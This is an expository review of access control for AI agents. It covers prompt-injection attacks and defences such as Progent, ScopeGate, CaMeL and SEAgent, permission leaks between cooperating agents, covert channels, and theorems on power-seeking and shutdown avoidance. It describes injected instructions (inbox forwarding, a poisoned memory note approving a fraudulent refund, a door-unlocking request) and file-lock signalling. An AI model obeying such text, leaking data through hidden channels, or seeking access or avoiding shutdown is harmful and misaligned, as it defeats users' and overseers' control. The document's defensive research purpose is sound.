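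On their own benchmark, this eliminated the high-risk calls that the injection attacks aimed for, and tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The defence collapsed when they let text from an email set the "recipient confirmed" marker, so it depends on keeping outside text away from the authorisation record. Once the host shows the agent the sending tool, the method does not check what the agent sends.

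### Rules about arguments that change during the task

The same tool can be safe or dangerous depending on its arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines permissions as rules about a tool's name and its allowed argument values, and the host blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a to-do email from Alice says. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. It contains instructions to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs to read mail, look up the account and post a message, so the rules have to allow those actions too. Once the agent has found the account name, the rules can be narrowed again to allow posting only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule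 allows sending email, so the host returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Nobody could have written the full set of rules from the original request, because the tasks were in an email that the agent had not yet read. Progent has a language model write the first rules from the user's request and propose changes as information arrives. Since an attacker's text can influence those proposals, a separate program compares the old rules with the new ones. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

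$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

In Progent, "policy" means a list of rules, not the behaviour an agent learns in training. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgement. A proposed change needs approval if it would allow any additional call, which was the case for 6% of proposed changes on AgentDojo.

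Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB, while task completion stayed about the same. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user, so the low figures did not depend on anyone refusing a request. The first set of rules alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues explain that in many of the benchmark's tasks, the user's request clearly defines the goal; real requests may be vaguer.

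When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. The experiment assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would not, for instance, allow payments to just anyone, so the result is a best case for human approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand and that malicious text in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen them. The solver shows when an update loosens the rules, but someone still has to reject it.

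Other researchers have also tested Progent. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that an agent with Progent took 1.2 times as long to run as an undefended one. In a test of all 629 attacks, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that Progent let through 20 more than the paper's own system did, so Progent's rate was at least 3.2%. This test differed from the one by Shi and colleagues, because *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of the software and Shi and colleagues had left out two of the benchmark's attack goals.

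The excluded attacks try to make the agent book a different hotel from the one it should choose. Both hotels are genuine, and booking a hotel is what the user asked for, so a rule that blocked the attack would also block the task. Shi and colleagues argue that even a person could not detect the attack, because the attacker controls the information about the hotels. A similar limit appeared when *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) rebuilt a medical-reporting agent with tighter controls, including narrower access. Two kinds of attack succeeded less often, but manipulating the diagnosis through the patient's data fields worked as well as before, because the agent has to read those fields to write the report.

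### Checking the account number

Developers who build agents with standard software may have to add their own check that the arguments in a tool call are authorised. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would also pass that check.

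Of the 35 developers who took part in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 8 limited which tools their agents could access or how the agents could use them, and 9 had access controls on data and tools.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and its tools and puts each call through these checks:

1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the destination account, must have values on an approved list.
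3. An amount of money must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a key that prevents the same payment from running twice.
5. The gate refuses anything that has not passed every check, including calls that cause an error.

In a demonstration, the model behind a merchant's agent output a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal procedure carried out the change on a simulated payment system, but ScopeGate refused the identical call because the account was not on the approved list. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 attempts in a prepared set of tricks, such as look-alike characters and malformed amounts. An earlier version had let one through, accepting the special value "not a number" because a computer does not count it as greater than the ceiling.

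A language model then spent 40 rounds trying to get past the gate, learning the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and none succeeded. The evidence that ScopeGate allows legitimate work is weaker. ScopeGate refused none of 10 harmless calls, but a gate that refused a quarter of harmless calls would pass this test about 6% of the time.

ScopeGate differs from Progent on who should write the rules. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. A merchant with one payout account can easily meet that condition, but an assistant that deals with new people every day cannot, since no operator could list every proper recipient in advance. Even a perfect list leaves some room for misuse, because the agent can still send a wrong amount below the ceiling to an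 approved account.

### Limiting what comes back

An agent that needs to know whether its user is free on Thursday often receives the whole calendar. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as an action on a specified part of a resource, such as reading the calendar for 15 October 2026. Each application describes its resources as a hierarchy, such as days within months within years. When the agent makes a call, the system determines which permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. The call fails if any remain, as when the agent asks to read three days but has permission for only two of them.

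AC4A also separates permission to create data from permission to change existing data. An agent asked to find room for a meeting might delete another event to make space. If it had permission to create events but not to write to existing ones, it could add the meeting but not delete or change other events.

Sharma and Grossman apply the same permissions to web pages. The application identifies which parts of a page show which resources, and the agent can use only the parts the user has allowed. They demonstrate the system through case studies, including a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet, so they have no attack-success rate to compare with Progent's. They also point out that an agent can still infer information it isn't allowed to see. For example, an agent that can see only this week's calendar may find an event marked "weekly" and infer that it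 also happens next week.

Limits on the data a tool returns have to work the first time, because a host can withdraw a tool halfway through a task but cannot remove what the model has already read without discarding the whole conversation.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Progent and ScopeGate check a tool call after outside text could already have influenced the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that plans. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from outside text, it calls a second model that has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or an address.

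CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before a tool runs, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. Although CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities", they are labels on data, much like the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied, and do not grant access by themselves.

Suppose the program reads a chat channel, asks the second model for Bob's email address and sends Bob a message. A malicious post in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees it. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that refuses recipients from untrusted sources would block that message, but it would also block a message to Bob's real address if the address came from the same channel, because both addresses would have the same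 tag.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested the two parts of the design separately. With the policy checks off and MiMo-v2.5 as the model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The separation of planning from outside text also failed in an unexpected way. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select among them. The program's structure stayed fixed, but the attacker controlled what it did through the file. This attack also succeeded only with the policy checks off.

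On the full AgentDojo benchmark, *SecureClaw* found that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent completed 59. Of the 629 tasks that included an attack, CaMeL completed 195 and Progent completed 337.

Security restrictions explain only part of this loss. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that, in failed tasks, CaMeL's programs often ran correctly but stopped too early, returning a list of emails or the contents of a bill instead of a final answer. Success depended partly on whether the underlying model could write a program that CaMeL could run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) identifies another cause. An ordinary agent sees a tool's output before deciding how to use it, while a CaMeL program must specify in advance how to read it. Developers must therefore describe the format of every tool's output, which ordinary tool descriptions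 often omit. They need to do this only once for each set of tools. Better documentation and more skilled models could recover some of the lost tasks.

CaMeL also increases the amount of text the models read and generate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task.

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so a plan that breaks a rule may not fail until late in its run. For example, a security team's rules may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the agent's program never asks for approval, the agent could spend a long time investigating an alert and then fail at the last call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair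 the program.

### Shells and browsers

Argument rules work best when each argument has a clear meaning. A command-line tool takes a single text argument, which can delete a folder, send a file abroad or start another program. Asking the user to approve each command leads to alert fatigue, according to *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), and assumes that the user understands what the command will do.

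The usual alternative is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that cuts a program off from resources such as the network or most of the disk. Adam and colleagues expect users to disable these restrictions quickly, because they need the network for their work. A sandbox also restricts access by type, not by purpose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can make the agent send sensitive data out in a plausible message.

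Tool calls that look harmless individually can be harmful together. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and then, when the user asked, publish the project on GitHub. Together, the two steps leaked the key. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

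Adam and colleagues propose putting a small sandbox around each effect inside a tool, such as one file write, and giving the sandbox a rule for each call. The rule could allow writing to the project's folder but not to the computer's settings. An automatic analysis of the tool's code then checks that every effect passes through a sandbox. In a trial on one existing tool server, the analysis correctly verified where the code used sandboxes and found effects that had none. The approach requires toolmakers to change their code, and a general command line would still be hard to describe this way.

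Browsers and desktop programs present a related difficulty, because a click on the same spot might mean "Save" at one moment and "Delete" the next. Progent does not handle graphical interfaces. AC4A can, but only if the application labels the parts of its pages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to 17 computer-use tasks, where the planning model has to prepare for many possible screens before seeing any of them. The models' output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. The defended agent had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase, but the paper attributes much of it to the length of the plans.

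### Permissions that cost more and expire

None of these designs gives an agent a reason to return a permission it has finished using. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes to charge for it. The agent starts each task with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others, within limits set by its owner, from a budget that refills over time. Each loan expires. The cost per minute is

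$$\rho=\frac{1}{1-\varphi}\sum_{g}h_g\,w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the power of borrowed permission $g$ (for example, 1 for reading and 3 for writing) and $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The fraction $\varphi$ measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination, here the one behind the GitHub attack: untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send something outside. With one of the three present, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third whatever the budget.

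Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository where anyone can write issues. It is charged 1.5 units a minute to read the code, since untrusted text is already present, and (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute to read and write together. If it reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six at a slightly raised rate of 14 units a minute for both, it spends 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. The agent sees these rates before it chooses, so it can tell that the least-privilege plan, which is also safer, uses fewer units.

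In a second scenario, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code. The agent borrows access to private repositories, each loan using more of its budget than the last, and obtains eight before too little remains for another. When it tries to publish through a public repository, the system blocks it. The budget then runs out, which ends all eight loans early. The system also blocks a second attempt, because the private code is still in the agent's conversation. The budget limits how much private code the agent can read, but only the ban on combining private access with public publishing keeps the code from leaking.

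Both scenarios come from a simulation with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet shown that agents respond to such prices. The guarantees also require every route to a resource to pass through the system that issues the loans, so a password stored inside a tool would defeat them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that short-lived, narrow credentials need extra infrastructure and can complicate work when their scope is tight. The ban on the dangerous combination also applies to honest requests. If the agent has read a stranger's comment, a user who then wants to move private code into a public repository would need the owner to approve an exception.

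## How permissions combine when agents delegate and share resources

The limits described so far apply to one agent at a time. But agents pass each other data, instructions and rights, so an organisation can restrict each agent correctly and still give the group authority it would have refused any single agent.

### Two narrow agents and a shared folder

Suppose a company has a file agent that summarises internal documents and a web agent that publishes posts. The file agent has no network access, and the web agent cannot open private files. They exchange drafts through one shared folder.

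| | Private files | Shared folder | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| File agent | read | read, write | none |
| Web agent | none | read, write | post |

Neither row combines access to private files with a way to publish, so an auditor who checks one agent at a time would approve both. The problem appears when the auditor redraws the table as a graph of where data can move. A read permission becomes an arrow from the resource to the agent, and a write permission becomes an arrow from the agent to the resource:

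private files → file agent ⇄ shared folder ⇄ web agent → public website

The joint authority of the two agents is a matter of reachability in this graph. The auditor starts with the private files, adds everything that an arrow leads to, and repeats this until nothing new appears:

$$R_0=\{\text{private files}\},\qquad R_{k+1}=R_k\cup\{y : x\to y\text{ for some }x\in R_k\}$$

The first round adds the file agent, the second the folder, the third the web agent and the fourth the website. Private text can therefore become public even though no agent has permission to publish it. If the web agent also reads comments on its posts, a stranger's comment requesting a document could reach the file agent through the folder, and the stranger could then receive the document on the website.

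In *Robust Composition* (2006), Miller compares several ways to check an arrangement like this one. Looking up current permissions is trivial but unsafe, because it misses indirect access. The right quantity is eventual authority, meaning everything the programs will in fact be able to bring about, but nobody can calculate it in general because it depends on how every program behaves. An auditor can calculate two larger sets that contain it:

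$$\text{eventual authority}\subseteq\text{behaviour-based bound}\subseteq\text{topology-based bound}$$

The topology-based bound is the reachability calculation above. It assumes that every program passes on whatever it can, so it never misses a path in the graph, but it rejects many harmless arrangements. The behaviour-based bound also accounts for what some trusted programs do. For example, the company could replace the folder with a short program that accepts only a number from 1 to 100, the count of finished documents, and forwards it to the web agent. The arrows would still connect the private files to the website, but anyone who had checked the program's code would know that no document could pass through it in one piece. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds.

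A behaviour-based bound is only as reliable as the knowledge of the behaviour. An auditor can justify such a bound for twenty lines of ordinary code, but not for a language model that has agreed not to forward private text, because a message in the model's input may change what it does. The auditor should therefore assume that each agent can pass on anything it reads, and rely on ordinary programs to block the paths between agents.

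### Delegation that only narrows

An agent may also pass rights to sub-agents that it starts to handle parts of a large task, since each needs some access. Under attenuation, a sub-agent can receive only a subset of its parent's rights.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) turns this into a formal rule for coding agents. Each capability pairs a type of effect, such as writing a file, with a scope that limits the arguments. A trusted step creates the first capabilities for the task, and a parent agent can derive others only by narrowing them. For example, a parent that may write anywhere in a project can let a sub-agent write to the project's documentation, but not to the user's home folder. However long the chain of delegation, no agent can exceed the authority that existed at the start. Injected text may influence which rights a sub-agent requests, but it cannot increase the total authority.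 If the task needs something else, the system may ask the user to approve one additional capability.

The guarantee fails when the parent hands over its whole credential. A sub-agent that receives the broad GitHub token to fix one typo can write to every repository the user can access, and GitHub cannot distinguish its requests from the parent's. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes only names, so the copying program needs all the user's file permissions, while `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` passes two files that the shell has already opened.

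Attenuation limits the sub-agents as a group to the parent's permissions, but it does not keep those permissions separate. Suppose a parent can read private files and post to the website. It gives the file agent only the first permission and the web agent only the second. Each sub-agent can do less than the parent, but with the shared folder they can together post private files to the website, as the parent could. Splitting the permissions protects the files only if the company also controls how data passes between the sub-agents.

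An agent that receives authority from two parents may hold a combination of rights that neither parent had. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs for this reason. One records who gave authority to whom, and that authority should only narrow as it is passed on. The other records where information came from and where it can go. A host should check both before each tool call, since the first shows whether the agent holds the right and the second shows whether the text behind the request is allowed to trigger its use.

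*Conflux* (2026) includes a similar rule in its model of an agent that serves several people. Suppose Ava is authorised to perform an action but Ben is not, and Ben tries to get the agent to do it by supplying information. The agent may act on Ava's information, or on Ava's and Ben's together, but not on Ben's alone. Ava can also grant Ben more authority, up to the limit of her own. *Conflux* treats collusion between two people who are each authorised as a separate policy question, so its rule does not by itself determine what two cooperating people should be able to do.

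### When every call is authorised

The leak through the folder takes four tool calls: read a private file, write to the folder, read from the folder, and post. Each is within the permissions of the agent that makes it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this pattern semantic privilege escalation. If $I$ is the set of effects that the authorisation was intended to cover and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the calls in order, the definition amounts to

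$$\mathrm{effect}(a_i)\in I\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathrm{effect}(a_1\circ a_2\circ\dots\circ a_n)\notin I$$

A check on each call compares the agent, the tool and the arguments with a list of permissions. When the web agent posts, the check confirms that the agent is allowed to post to the company's site. The check has no record that the text was in a private file three calls earlier, and examining the text may not reveal this if the file agent has reworded it. The attack doesn't exploit a software flaw, so patching doesn't help.

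The calls may also be weeks apart. In an illustrative case from Chu's survey, a customer sends a support agent a PDF about a missing refund. The PDF contains an instruction in tiny text to remember that refunds over $500 for a certain user need no verification. The agent saves this in its long-term memory and answers the ticket normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs of both sessions look routine. The memory works like the shared folder, except that it connects an agent to its own later sessions.

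*Conflux* defines escalation as a property of a single action, so a sequence escalates only if one of its actions does. The apparent conflict with Chu's definition comes mainly from a difference in what the check has to consider. Under *Conflux*, the check must consider everyone who influenced the action. In the refund case, the customer influenced the approval and has no right to approve refunds, so the approval itself would count as escalation. A check on one call can therefore catch the attack if it has the history of that call. In this case, the record of who wrote the note must be kept with the note for six weeks.

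### Rules about whole paths

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated an attack in which one agent exploits another's permissions. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside source. It has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no tool for unlocking doors, but the framework, AIOS-AutoGen, broadcasts its message to every agent. The lock agent complies with the request, which makes it a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler.

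Their defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and no program can waive them. It keeps a graph of each round of work, with arrows for messages between agents, tool calls, tool results and database retrievals. Every agent, tool and database has labels. For example, an agent is either trusted or unverified, and a tool has low, moderate or high sensitivity. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against rules that each describe a path. One rule blocks any path, however long, from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. The path from search agent to lock agent to unlocking tool fits this rule, so SEAgent refuses the call even though the lock agent has permission to make it.

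On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases against an undefended agent, 0.8% against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and none against SEAgent. But these attacks involve only one agent. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they show only that SEAgent blocks one such attack, the door attack.

The evidence on legitimate tasks is also stronger for single agents. On API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool-using tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The multi-agent tests used nine agents for travel tasks and five for mortgage tasks. SEAgent completed 74% of the travel goals, compared with 72% for an undefended system, and 63% of the mortgage goals, compared with 52%. Ji and colleagues skipped the labels and rule enforcement in these tests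 because a language model simulated the tools, so the figures don't measure how often the rules would interrupt legitimate cooperation.

SEAgent, as Ji and colleagues set it up, would probably miss a leak through the shared folder. It adds a new node for each tool call, and no arrow connects the file agent's write to the web agent's later read. The standard rule against leaking personal data covers only the tool that sends email. A developer could label everything in the folder as personal and add a rule against posting such data, but this would also block every harmless post drafted there.

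SEAgent explicitly assumes that agents escalate privileges only when adversarial external input prompts them, so most of its standard rules describe paths that begin at an untrusted source. If a trusted lock agent opened the door on its own initiative during an ordinary request, the path would run from a trusted user through a trusted agent. Those rules would not match it, and SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule. Experiments on the agents themselves are needed to determine whether they escalate without adversarial prompting.

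### Checking the design before deployment

SEAgent examines paths while agents work. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes to examine them beforehand, from the permissions alone. Under least autonomy, an agent's effective authority includes the actions of every agent it could influence:

$$\mathcal{E}(U)=\bigcup_{V\ \text{reachable from}\ U}\mathcal{A}(V)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions assigned to agent $V$, and $U$ counts as reachable from itself. Agent $U$ can influence $V$ if $V$ can read something that $U$ can write, or if the two can exchange messages.

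In a large company this would connect nearly everyone, so Parisel keeps only the connections that span distant parts of the organisation. The company arranges its resources in a tree of divisions and departments. The distance between two different resources is

$$d=F\cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both and $F$, between 1 and 2, rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering meet one level below the top, so a sensitive resource in each gives 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two sensitive resources that meet only at the top are 0.875 apart. An arrow from $U$ to $V$ stays in the graph if the largest distance between something $U$ writes and something $V$ reads is at least a threshold θ.

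The design passes if no agent's effective authority spans more than a set distance, the company has approved every arrow, and no two agents form a dangerous pair. A pair is dangerous if one agent can approve the other's access and either can influence the other, or if their connection joins areas the company wants to keep apart.

The example has ten agents, a θ of about 0.22 and a limit of 0.5 on each agent's span. An agent in Finance can write wire transfers and entries in a queue of signing authorisations. An agent outside Finance reads that queue and a release manifest, and authority over the queue can unlock the manifest. The two agents' own permissions span about 0.05 and 0.22, and their effective authority spans 0.22, so both are well within the limit. The analysis still flags them, because the agent that can authorise access to the manifest can also influence the agent that uses it.

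The analysis would also flag the shared folder, provided the website and the private files are far enough apart in the tree. The web agent writes to a folder that the file agent reads, so the web agent's effective authority would include reading private files. If the company makes the folder one-way, so that the file agent can only write to it and the web agent can only read from it, the leak is still possible. But the formula now compares the file agent's one writable resource with the web agent's one readable resource. Both are the folder, so the distance is zero and the arrow disappears for any threshold above zero, unless the agents can also message each other. Plain reachability would have found this path, so a company that uses the threshold to shorten its list of warnings needs a separate check for short paths like this one.

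Parisel describes the method as a way to flag arrangements for review, and has not tested it on a working system. It doesn't account for the order in which agents act, and it assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it. The results also depend on the tree, labels and thresholds, which the company has to supply.

### Paths that nobody drew

Reachability covers only the channels drawn as arrows in the graph, and some are easy to leave out. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. The program may be hostile, and its owner may have other programs running on the same computer.

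Some of the leaks that Lampson lists are obvious, such as saving the data in the owner's directory or sending a message. Others use mechanisms that nobody designed for communication. A program can encode a few bits in its bill, or vary how heavily it uses the processor so that the owner can read the signal by measuring the computer's speed. It can also use file locks on systems that do not let one program write a file while another has it open. The program opens a file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0, and the owner tries to open the same file to read the bit. Two more files keep the sender and receiver synchronized.

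On a system with such locks, the file agent could still signal to the web agent after the obvious repair, which is to remove its permission to write to the shared folder. It could do so by opening files that it may only read. This is much harder than leaving a document in a folder, because both agents would have to use the same signalling code, but the graph would show no path between them. The program that forwards only a number from 1 to 100 has a similar weakness, since each number can carry up to 6.6 bits of a private file.

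Banning a program from calling any other program would confine it, but Lampson considers this impractical because the ban has to include calls to the operating system. Under a weaker rule, a confined program may call trusted programs, and any untrusted program it calls must also be confined. For agents, this means that confining a parent is useless if it can start an unconfined sub-agent. A confined program must also keep no memory between calls, which rules out the support agent's saved notes. The caller must determine what goes into the remaining channels, as when a customer works out the bill in advance. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

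Lampson doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Similarly, Miller's bounds exclude covert channels because the bounds describe models of systems, not the machines that run them. An audit that finds no path therefore rules out only paths through the channels the auditor listed. Isolated agents have since communicated through a service they shared.

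### When no algorithm can tell

The other classical limit concerns rights that change over time. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) extends Lampson's table of permissions with commands that alter it. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, can add or delete rights and create or destroy users and files. The paper's safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that did not contain it before.

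They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system of this kind. The proof uses a table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer. Each subject in the table represents one cell of the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on the tape, and commands carry out the machine's moves. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for every machine. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected errors in two of the original paper's other arguments and showed that the question remains undecidable under several more intuitive definitions of safety.

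The result depends on what the commands can do. An algorithm exists if each command performs only one basic operation. One also exists if no command can create anything, but it may be far too slow to use. A designer can also choose rules that are easy to analyse. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described such a system in the same year, whose safety can be checked in time proportional to its size. Miller complains that people often misread the 1976 theorem as saying the calculation is never possible.

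The theorem could apply to a host that lets agents create sub-agents and grant rights under arbitrary conditions. A host that only allows attenuation avoids the problem for any right the first agent lacks, because no sub-agent can obtain it.

A correct answer to the safety question would not settle the case of the shared folder, because the question concerns permissions and not authority. The file agent copied private files into the folder, and the web agent published them without ever gaining the right to read private files. An algorithm would therefore correctly report that this right cannot leak, even though the files were published.

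## When gaining more access serves an agent's goal

The file agent and the web agent could leak private documents using only the permissions they already had. An agent may also act to gain more permissions if they would help it reach its goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the broader possibility that an agent acts to gain power of any kind.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence, and it applies well to access to data and tools. For example, an assistant that can edit every calendar in a company can do everything it could do with its user's calendar alone, and more. The extra access would be useful whether its goal was to shorten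 meetings, keep Fridays free or fill the largest room, so an observer could guess that more access would help without knowing the goal.

Some AI researchers objected that such reasoning projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) responded with theorems in which the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the agent's environment.

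### One outcome against two

Suppose an assistant must choose once between working with its present permissions and getting broader access. Its present permissions lead to one lasting outcome, X, while broader access lets it pick between two others, Y and Z. Nobody knows the assistant's goal, so we draw each outcome's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Discounting is negligible, so only the lasting outcome matters.

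Each of the three outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Getting access is the best choice whenever that outcome is Y or Z, so

$$P(\text{access is best})=\frac{k}{k+1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

where $k$ is the number of outcomes behind the access, here 2. If an engineer removes Z, the probability falls to 1/2. With nine outcomes behind the access, it is 9/10.

These fractions are shares of possible goals. An actual assistant has a particular goal, so 2/3 is not the chance that it will ask for access. The fraction also doesn't measure how much the access is worth. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, X has an average reward of 1/2 and the better of Y and Z averages 2/3, so the access route is worth 1/6 more on average.

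The probability also depends on whether the rewards are independent. If Y and Z are the same document produced with two different tools, a goal that favours one will favour the other, and the probability drops back towards 1/2. The number of tools behind a permission is therefore a poor measure of how many outcomes it makes available.

### What the theorems require

Turner and colleagues start with an environment's states, actions and transitions, and leave the reward open. They define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over many reward functions $R$, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

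$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}$ is the total discounted reward under the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ because the agent can't control already being there, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3.

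The main results do not depend on rewards being random. Suppose a reward function gives 10 to X, 5 to Y and 0 to Z. Those numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and the 10 goes to X in two of them and to Y or Z in the other four. When Turner and colleagues write that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that, whatever the starting numbers, it is optimal in at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative is. They note in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

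The theorems also require a symmetry in which the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow the other. This means that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. For results that hold at every discount factor, the copy has to match step by step, and this condition is hard to satisfy. When discounting is negligible, only the lasting outcomes have to match, but the agent's remaining options must share no states with the two sets.

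Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down meet the second version. The agent cannot leave shutdown once it gets there, but staying on keeps other outcomes within reach, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, it avoids the ghost that is about to kill it, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's score. All this assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see the whole state, and optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues caution that in many real tasks the agent cannot see the whole state, and that trained agents rarely behave optimally.

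More power is not always the better choice, even for an optimal agent. In one counterexample, a first move leads to a state with three possible lasting outcomes and a POWER of 3/4, while another leads to a state with only two of those outcomes and a POWER of 2/3. The first move is best with probability only 1/3, because for most goals it is a detour. Similarly, an agent that can already correct a file with an editing tool could do more with administrator rights, but getting them would only delay the correction. The post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* had earlier conceded that one of the claimed links between power and convergence was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

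Whether the agent can reverse its choice also matters. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then the states' POWER differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.01. So an agent that can always borrow a permission in one step, and return it in one step, has almost nothing to gain from holding it early, although lending permissions this way does not reduce what the agent can eventually do. The agent has a much stronger reason to take a permission that it can get only once.

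### Agents that do not behave optimally

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the assumption of optimal behaviour with a weaker one. They consider any procedure that takes in some setting θ, such as a reward function, and produces a choice between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if rearranging the numbers in θ can switch its choice from $A$ to $B$. Suppose every setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that lead to $B$, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Then, among all the rearrangements of any θ,

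$$\#\{\text{settings that favour }B\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\text{settings that favour }A\}$$

The proof works by counting. Each setting that favours $A$ is matched with $n$ settings that favour $B$, and none of these is matched with any other setting that favours $A$. In the example with X, Y and Z, $n$ is 2, because swapping X's reward with either Y's or Z's makes access the better choice.

The theorem covers procedures that are far from optimal. One is a simple learning program that tries actions, records their rewards and then keeps using whichever looked best. Another ignores θ and picks an outcome at random. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always makes the same choice, because that procedure is not retargetable.

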